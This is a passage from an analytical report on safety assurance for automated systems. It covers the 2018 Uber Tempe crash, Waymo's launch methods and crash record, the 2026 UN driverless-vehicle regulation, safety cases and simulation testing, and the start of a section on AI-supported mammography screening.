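| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response | Operator |
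| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
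| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins | Looking down, then up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

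The software detected Herzberg in good time but never predicted that she would cross. It kept changing its label for her, and each change erased her tracking history. The software then treated her as a new object with no known movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it mislabeled her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

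### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

Part of the problem was that, by design, the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road anywhere but at a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered real jaywalkers on the road. So Uber had prepared its operators for this hazard but had not made sure that the software could handle it.

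Uber's driving record gave little warning. Its cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, they had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode across all test sites, and no car hit a pedestrian in any of them. But that record reflected how the software and the operators performed together, so it could not show what the software would do when the operator was not watching.

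### The braking that Uber held back

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and the operator could take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. But no alert sounded at the start of that second, so the operator had no signal to act. If the software then calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent the crash, it did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. In STPA, this is an unsafe control action of the first type, "not given".

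The delay was a bad design choice, but removing it would probably not have prevented this crash. Braking that increases at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach the limit of 7 metres per second squared. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car would have reached full braking only at about the moment it hit her. By then, earlier errors in predicting her path had used up most of the available time.

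The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber went ahead with testing without fully replacing the functions it had disabled.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations it slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function worked. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the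 result. An ordinary XC90 at the same speed either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### One operator

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

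The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, according to the NTSB. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. If hazards arose at random moments, she could be relied on to catch only about two in three, even if she reacted perfectly whenever she was not looking down.

Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. During the same period, Uber went from two people in each car to one.

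Each of these decisions had a reason, and each made safety depend more on the operator. But the division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the operator alone was an adequate safeguard.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

People are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a serious failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 4% per trip, and a 4% rate would be far too high for a car on a public road. But the operator may feel that 73 uneventful trips are strong evidence that the car is safe.

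Attention also fades with time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people in a simulated automated car watched for hazards for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the task demanding and stressful. The Tempe crash happened 39 minutes after the car entered public roads.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how much it helps to make sure that operators keep their eyes on the road. In the study, 106 Volvo Cars employees supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary dummy car or a bag of rubbish about three seconds ahead. For 76 of the drivers, the automated car did not brake by itself.

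Of those 76, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Most of the drivers had received reminders that kept their eyes on the road, and some had attended a class on the system's limits. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

The 28% is good evidence that checking where drivers look does not show whether they are ready to take over. It is not an estimate of how often they would hit a pedestrian, because some may have thought a rubbish bag was not worth swerving for, and all of them knew they were on a test track.

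*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that did use pedestrians. It put 48 people in a driving simulator and told them that the automation could not respond to any hazard. With the automation on, they looked at a pedestrian stepping out or a car turning across their path about as early as when driving themselves, but they braked or steered 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later. At 45 mph, a car covers 66 feet in one second. The drives lasted only nine minutes, with an event about every minute, so long hours of boredom cannot explain the delay.

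The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. A one-second delay would use up a quarter to a half of that time, but probably still leave enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018. By then it had made changes to almost every part of the system:

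- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- The one-second delay was gone. The car braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and the limit on how quickly braking could build up was four times higher. Full braking now took 0.35 seconds to reach instead of 1.4.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should control the brakes.
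- Two people rode in each car again. Nobody spent more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, independent of the development team, took over operational safety and training. Any employee could ask for testing to stop. Uber expected a full safety management system to take four to five years.

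Uber also restricted its testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Braking from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance needed from 45 mph, so these limits may have reduced the danger as much as any of the software changes.

The new camera would probably have caught the Tempe operator on her first lap, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. It would help less with drivers like those Victor and colleagues found, who watch the road and still do not act.

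### What the rerun showed

Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and predicted that she would cross. It started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car did not hit her.

This result is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults behind the crash, and any developer should run such a test. But it is very weak evidence that the car was safe in general. By the formula behind the rule of three, one trial without a failure is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 95%. Even that limit is too optimistic, because Uber's engineers knew exactly which event the software had to pass.

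Volvo's 20 variations were a better test because they included cases where Herzberg walked a little faster or at a different angle. But she walked in a straight line at a steady speed in all of them. A general test would need pedestrians who stop, turn back, or push prams and shopping trolleys, in different light and with realistic sensor errors. It would also have to include the people in the car, whom Uber's simulation left out.

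False alarms need testing too, since they were the reason for the one-second delay. Uber reported that removing the delay had not caused more needless hard braking. However, its cars were then driving at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would happen at their earlier speed of 45 mph.

### Who was to blame

In 2019 a prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

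The NTSB, which does not decide legal liability, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

Critics of this kind of outcome say that the human in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink argues that companies automate what they can and leave people to deal with whatever the system cannot handle. He holds people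 responsible only if they have a realistic chance to intervene, in line with the Delft group's four properties. He also says that people tend to blame the driver even when they know that the driver could not reasonably have prevented the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* says that long periods of supervision weaken a driver's ability to take over.

The argument fits the Patriot crews better than it fits Vasquez. She had at least three weeks of training. She also knew that Uber banned phones, which Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, stressed in a separate statement. She had a clear view of the road, and watching it was her main job. Nothing about the car's design forced her to stream a television show, and she would have had enough time to act if she had been watching the road.

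But Landsberg also called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and described Vasquez's behaviour as automation complacency, which he said was common in all modes of transport. If it is that common, Uber should have planned for it. Vasquez failed in her duty, but Uber had also built a test programme in which one person's lapse could kill someone. A court can deal with an operator's failure after a crash, but an assessor has to estimate beforehand how often operators will fail, and a rule against phones does not provide that estimate.

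### Test drivers in 2026

Companies still use human monitors to test cars with new software or in new areas, even where they also run driverless taxis. Sudden braking and swerving can injure these monitors. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, summarises workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. The records list at least 24 such injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash.

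Zoox drivers said in July 2026 that their cars still braked too hard when the software detected objects that weren't there. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent this problem. But hard braking is sometimes the right response. One Waymo test driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked sharply for children in its path.

There is much less public evidence about how well companies supervise these drivers. A former Tesla employee has alleged that the company's robotaxi tests in Texas were dangerous and lacked oversight. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require every developer to submit a safety report before testing on public roads, and that the regulator check whether the developer had a plan for monitoring its operators. Such reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California.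 Injury records also do not show how often test drivers look away or how quickly they take over.

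## Driverless taxis and the 2026 UN regulation

A driverless taxi has nobody in the front seat to catch the software's mistakes, which was the job of Uber's operator in Tempe. Its developer must therefore decide before launch whether the car is safe enough without an operator. Counting deaths over many test miles can't settle this, because deaths are too rare.

### Why test miles cannot settle it

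In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the human record in the United States of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no worse is:

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Any significant change to the software restarts the count, and developers change their software often.

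Injuries are more common than deaths, so road tests provide more evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

Alphabet's Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 56.7 million miles without anyone behind the wheel by January 2025. It reported 127 million by September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million around mid-2026.

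But those miles included two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit traffic waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. Neither death appears to be the software's fault, but the human rate of 1.09 counts every road death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include them. With two deaths, the same calculation requires about 580 million miles.

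Waymo also drove nearly all of these miles after opening its service to passengers, so it did not have them as evidence when it decided to launch. It can use them to judge afterwards whether that decision was right.

### How Waymo decides to launch

Waymo aims for "absence of unreasonable risk", a term from car industry standards that sets no numerical limit. It first analyses hazards in the hardware, the driving behaviour and the running of the service, using STPA among other methods. Engineers then test the software in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a human monitor. Some simulations replay recorded traffic with the new software in control to estimate how often it would crash in ordinary service, while others focus on emergencies.

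For the emergencies, Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), a model of a human driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. The modelled driver still needs time to recognise a threat and respond. NIEON is a much stricter benchmark than the average driver, because many real crashes involve distraction or alcohol.

Before a release, senior staff review the results and the residual risk. They judge several categories of hazard separately, so good results in one do not automatically make up for bad results in another. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), monitoring after launch shows whether the cars are meeting the metrics used to approve the release.

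This is close to the loop described at the start of this report. The main difference is at the third step. Waymo sets criteria in advance, but outsiders cannot see most of the values, so they cannot check whether the company changed any of them after a disappointing result.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In 2021 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company was already running its service. They reconstructed 72 crashes from 2008 to 2017 and replaced one of the human drivers with the Waymo software. Where possible, they ran a crash twice, once with the software in the role of the driver who started the conflict and once in the role of the driver who had to respond.

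| Waymo's role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three simulations with no change, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

The perfect score in the first row is the less impressive result, because many of these crashes began when somebody sped or ran a red light, and software that obeys the law will not do either. The second row is the harder test. A 2022 follow-up study compared Waymo with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, in 16 of the reconstructed conflicts. The model avoided 10 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo avoided 12 and reduced the risk by 93%.

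A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that the sample includes only crashes in which a human driver failed, so it leaves out situations that people handle without thinking and only software gets wrong. In Tempe, the software in Uber's car kept changing its classification of a woman with a bicycle, a mistake that a sober person watching the road would not make.

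The attentive driver model also ignores how a careful person would have driven before the danger appeared. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a primary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That may well be right for a driver already doing 17 mph, but a careful parent at drop-off time might have been going slower.

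### The crash record since launch

Kusano and colleagues published the main peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers the 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, cites the comparison's results: 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists.

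The human benchmark comes from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. It leaves out motorways, which the taxis did not use at the time, and gives more weight to the streets where the taxis drive most. It also corrects for minor crashes that people never report to the police.

These corrections address much of the objection that Waymo drives on easier roads, but not all of it, since a company can still keep its cars off the road in bad weather. The estimated 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes is also imprecise because there were so few such crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% reduction to a 99% reduction. Even the low end would be a big improvement. The study is far too small to estimate the effect on deaths.

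Insurance claims show a similar pattern. A study that the Department for Transport also cites covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo, which supplied the mileage. The injury result is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars are newer than many that people drive, but the reduction in injury claims was still 90% when the researchers compared them only with recent models.

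There is good evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than the average driver. But the department points out that "average" includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. Beating that average does not show that a taxi drives as well as a careful person, the standard both the UN and Britain have chosen. The results also cover only one company.

Some harms never show up in crash statistics. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and taxis stood in junctions and blocked traffic. A test of one car at one dark light would have missed this problem, because it came from many cars sharing the same remote workers.

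*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues for considering legal, regulatory and ethical issues alongside net risk, the overall balance of harm. A fleet could reduce net risk by halving road deaths and still break a law that protects children.

### What the UN adopted

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) calls them the first international regulation for such systems. The rules have two parallel texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify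 their own cars.

Neither text governs Waymo's American taxis today. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected this to take about a month. The other text only obliges countries to start their own process for deciding what to adopt. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States "almost certainly will not" copy that text into national law, though it expects the text to influence regulators and manufacturers anyway.

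The central standard is that the car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It must also be free from unreasonable risk. More specifically, its driving "shall not cause a collision", it must detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task, and it must try to reduce the severity of any crash it cannot avoid. It must also obey traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. Sidley notes that the January draft set no quantitative performance requirements.

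The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's management system, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this to the forum in March, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, from development until the cars leave service. It must assign responsibility for safety, and both internal and independent external auditors must check it periodically. Uber had no such system in 2018, and an audit might have caught that. But an audit of a company's procedures can't show how often the car will hit something, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, points out in its comments on the draft.

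### The safety case

A safety case has three kinds of parts. A claim is a statement about the system, an argument is the reasoning for why the claim should follow from the evidence, and the evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. Large claims rest on smaller ones. The manufacturer also has to describe the car's operational design domain, including the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, light and traffic.

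Here is an invented fragment about school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out.

- **Claim:** In this city, by day and night, the taxi does not endanger children who are getting on or off a school bus.
- **Argument:** The taxi recognises the bus and its signals in time to stop. It stays put until the signals end. If it is unsure, it asks a remote worker, who gives the right answer.
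- **Evidence:** 3,000 simulated approaches without an illegal pass, 60 approaches on a track with a real bus, and records of how remote workers answered test questions.

By the rule of three, the simulations support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only for approaches like the simulated ones. An assessor can ask whether a van ever half hid the simulated bus, or whether the remote workers answered their test questions at the end of a long shift. If the taxi later passes a bus illegally, the company can find out which line of the argument was wrong. A statement that the taxi had passed all its tests would not help the assessor or the company do this.

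A safety case may be biased because its author wants to conclude that the vehicle is safe. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supports safety cases but warns that without independent checks they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to evaluate them or require independent experts to do so.

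The Alliance for Automotive Innovation disagrees. It says that approval before launch does not fit American law, and that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. It prefers audits of the paperwork and enforcement after deployment. It also complains that the draft does not say whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, or who is liable if an approved car is unsafe.

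The complaint about capacity is serious, but if regulators cannot follow the argument that a driverless car is safe, that is a reason to train them or hire people who can, not to do without a review. The complaint also weakens the alliance's own proposal, since an auditor who cannot assess a safety case before launch will not find it much easier afterwards.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

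The UN rules require a combination of virtual, track and road tests. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anybody. Track tests use a real car but cover far fewer situations. Road tests include situations that nobody thought to simulate, but they consist mostly of uneventful driving.

A simulation is useful only if its results match reality, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and explain their limits. Regulators then assess the tools as well as the results. The standard way to test the tools is to run the same situations on a computer and on a track and compare the results.

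In an invented example, a simulated taxi stops at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian in all of 10,000 runs. The developer repeats 50 of the runs on a track. On dry asphalt the real taxi stops within 0.2 metres of the predicted spot, but on wet asphalt it sometimes goes 1.4 metres further. The 10,000 runs are therefore decent evidence of safety on dry roads but no evidence of safety on wet roads, where the error can be larger than the margin. Another million runs would not help until the developer fixes the model of the tyres and brakes.

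Simulated braking is easy to check because engineers can measure real braking. It is much harder to show that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, or that a computer-generated image causes the same software errors as low sun on a wet windscreen. In aviation, even simulations built on real radar recordings relied on a simplified model of the pilot.

The alliance finds the credibility rules excessive because they extend to the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation. It has a point that a regulator should care more about whether the outputs are right. But it also objects that the draft gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. It would be difficult to satisfy both complaints, because a regulator who can't say how many tests are enough has to look at the process and the people instead.

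Authorities may also run their own tests. In spring 2026 the drafting group was discussing guidance that would let authorities choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the car's permitted conditions, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. This would help guard against software tuned to a known list of tests. Another proposal is that participants in companies' tests should resemble the car's future users and should not all be engineers. If a car crashed during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the software played a part, show before approval what it had fixed.

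### Monitoring after launch

Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must monitor how they perform, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to update the safety case. They must report critical events promptly and include other trends in periodic reports. Every car must also record data that investigators can retrieve.

The alliance says the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could cover somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also says a threshold based on towing would include trivial bumps, because a driverless car may need a tow after minor sensor damage. Consumer Reports is more concerned about information missing from the reports. It wants them to state whether the car was outside its permitted conditions and whether a remote worker was involved, and to include the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate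 a crash rate.

Both are right about the problem they address. Too many trivial reports would make the important ones hard to find, but recording each report's severity would solve this without leaving any out.

### Who is a competent and careful driver?

The UN standard of a competent and careful driver is hard to test against. No database gives a crash rate for such drivers, because police records do not show how careful a driver usually is. Consumer Reports and the alliance disagree about who should check a safety case, but both say the standard needs objective criteria. The alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist".

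A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose their approach, but they should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could use a model of a reference driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, a list of behaviours expected of a good driver, or both. The guidance would not favour any approach.

Because of that flexibility, two companies could both claim to meet the UN standard with cars that drive quite differently. For example, a taxi that approaches a line of parked cars near a school at 20 mph would pass under a reference model that measures only reactions, provided it brakes as quickly as an alert person. The same taxi would fail under a list of behaviours that includes slowing down near schools, even if no child appeared.

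The alliance would drop the human driver as a benchmark for now and rely on "absence of unreasonable risk". This standard is familiar, but it sets no numerical limit either, so someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

Britain's law commissions considered three safety standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. When an earlier government proposed the first, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired, while others doubted that the cars could meet it. British law now requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and overall road safety to be better than it would be without them. Crash data could show whether the second condition is met,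 but only after the cars are on the road.

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Detailed rules reduce disagreement about individual tests. If a rule specifies the speed of the car and the path of the pedestrian, two laboratories should reach the same verdict. But a car can pass every listed test and still fail in a situation that is not on the list, so the people who write the list have to judge when it is long enough. The UN approach leaves more of the judgement to the manufacturer and to the authority that reviews each case and decides whether the safety argument is good enough.

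Neither approach produces a numerical safety threshold that a car must meet before launch, such as one serious injury per so many million miles. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

### Has anyone covered all the dangerous situations?

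Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatically checking systems for errors, has the more basic objection that no accepted criterion can show that a set of driving tests covers all the dangerous situations. Engineers who test ordinary software can measure coverage, for example the share of the program's branches that their tests have run, so they know what they have not tested. A company can report a billion simulated miles of driving without knowing whether they included the dangerous situations.

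Li and Sifakis (2025) write in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that such a criterion would have to account for the structure of the road, the distribution of moving objects and the uncertainties of operation. They also warn that strong economic incentives push people to look for evidence that existing systems are as safe as human drivers.

The objection has experimental support. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports tests of four openly available driving programs: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The researchers designed critical situations in which the vehicles' positions and speeds leave little room for error. They found major defects in all four programs, including crashes, software failures and traffic violations. According to the paper, random simulation would have had difficulty finding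 these defects.

Simulator runs generated at random rarely test a difficult decision. Suppose a taxi needs 6 seconds to cross a junction, and another car is approaching at 15 metres per second. The decision is difficult only when that car is about 6 × 15 = 90 metres away. The taxi should wait if the car is much closer and can go if it is much further away. If the simulator picks a distance at random between 0 and 300 metres, and the difficult zone is 6 metres wide, 2% of the runs are informative. If a defect appears only when three such independent quantities are all in their difficult zones, it will appear in 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of the runs, or 1 in 125,000.

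Testing at the edge is therefore far more efficient, much like the adaptive stress testing of ACAS X. But testers still have to know which quantities matter. The junction test varies distances and speeds, so it would never reveal that the software loses track of a bicycle whenever it changes the bicycle's label.

The results also apply to four open programs in 2024. They show that the testing method works and that these programs had serious faults, but they are weak evidence about Waymo because no company runs a large taxi service on any of the four without changes.

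Under the UN guidance being discussed in spring 2026, manufacturers could judge test coverage by the operating environment, the car's abilities, the types of situation and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, however, none of these alone can document coverage robustly. For tests of how a car copes when it has to stop driving itself, the proposal asks manufacturers to justify the number of situations they chose. The drafters removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The alliance complains that manufacturers face an "infinite test space" with no indication of where to stop. This is Sifakis's objection from the point of view of the people who have to pay for the tests.

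The main reason to accept a safety case, even though nobody can show that it is complete, is that the alternatives have the same gap and make it harder to see. A fixed list of tests is also incomplete, and developers will tune their software to it. Road miles sample the real world, but the rare events come too late to inform the launch. In a safety case, the company has to state which situations it considered and why it thinks they are enough, so outsiders can challenge its reasoning and later events can disprove it. A safety case should not convince anyone that it covers every dangerous situation, and its value depends a great deal on what the company does when it encounters one that the case missed.

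### The school buses

In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. Waymo said the taxi had approached from an angle where it could not see the signals. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Waymo taxis also passed school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, where the school district used bus cameras to count 19 cases between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. In one, a child had only just crossed in front of the taxi and was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. The district asked the company to keep its taxis off the streets while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined.

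In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless taxis can consist of just a software update, and Waymo had already finished installing this one on 17 November. The school district also helped Waymo record the lights and stop arms on the district's buses. But Waymo's taxis kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

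One of the later cases shows why the fix was so difficult. On 12 January, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, a taxi came upon a stopped bus and its software prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. The software had identified the right question and referred it to a person, so an update that only improved its recognition of buses would not have prevented the worker's error.

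No child was hurt in these incidents, so they barely affect the crash statistics, but they show that the correction loop worked poorly. People outside Waymo supplied much of the evidence, from a bystander's phone and the buses' cameras. Waymo responded within weeks, but it declared the problem fixed before showing that the fix worked on real streets.

Showing that the new software worked would have taken a long time from street driving alone. Suppose Waymo's taxis met 100 stopped school buses a week in Austin. (The district's count does not include the real figure, and Consumer Reports complains about this missing denominator.) Nineteen illegal passes in 14 weeks would then be a rate of about 1.4%. To show that the new software had brought the rate below 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 30 weeks, or most of a school year. Simulation and track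 tests could speed this up if they included the remote workers.

Waymo could also have changed the operating context while it collected the evidence, by keeping taxis away from stopped buses at the start and end of the school day. This would have cost some fares, but the Austin district was asking for restrictions for only a few hours a day. Uber accepted much tighter limits when it resumed testing after the Tempe crash.

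The UN rules would at least have required a manufacturer to report safety-related events and to update its list of hazards and its safety case. They may help less with the mistake of 12 January. The UN drafting group's May 2026 list of future work includes remote assistance among the subjects that the first version does not address.

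## Breast cancer screening by radiologists with AI

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), Swedish researchers tested radiologists and AI together on real patients, rather than testing the AI alone. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They then followed the women for at least two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

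European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. But double reading takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The paper reports a trial of whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

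### The harms to look for

The most serious harm is a missed cancer. Doctors may later diagnose it between two screenings as an interval cancer, which generally has a worse prognosis. Some interval cancers were not visible at the last screening, but in retrospective studies about 20% to 30% of all interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Removing the second radiologist could increase that share.

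A needless recall brings a healthy woman back for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the consequences.

Overdiagnosis is harder to see. This happens when screening finds a real cancer that would never have troubled the woman, and doctors treat it. The risk is highest for low-grade in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue. Older detection software gave some reason to worry about this. In one study that Lång and colleagues cite, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics adopted such software, with no matching rise in invasive cancers, although the increase could have been due to chance.

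AI can also make radiologists' own readings worse. They may look less carefully at an image that the software has rated low-risk, or accept a wrong suggestion.

### One radiologist or two

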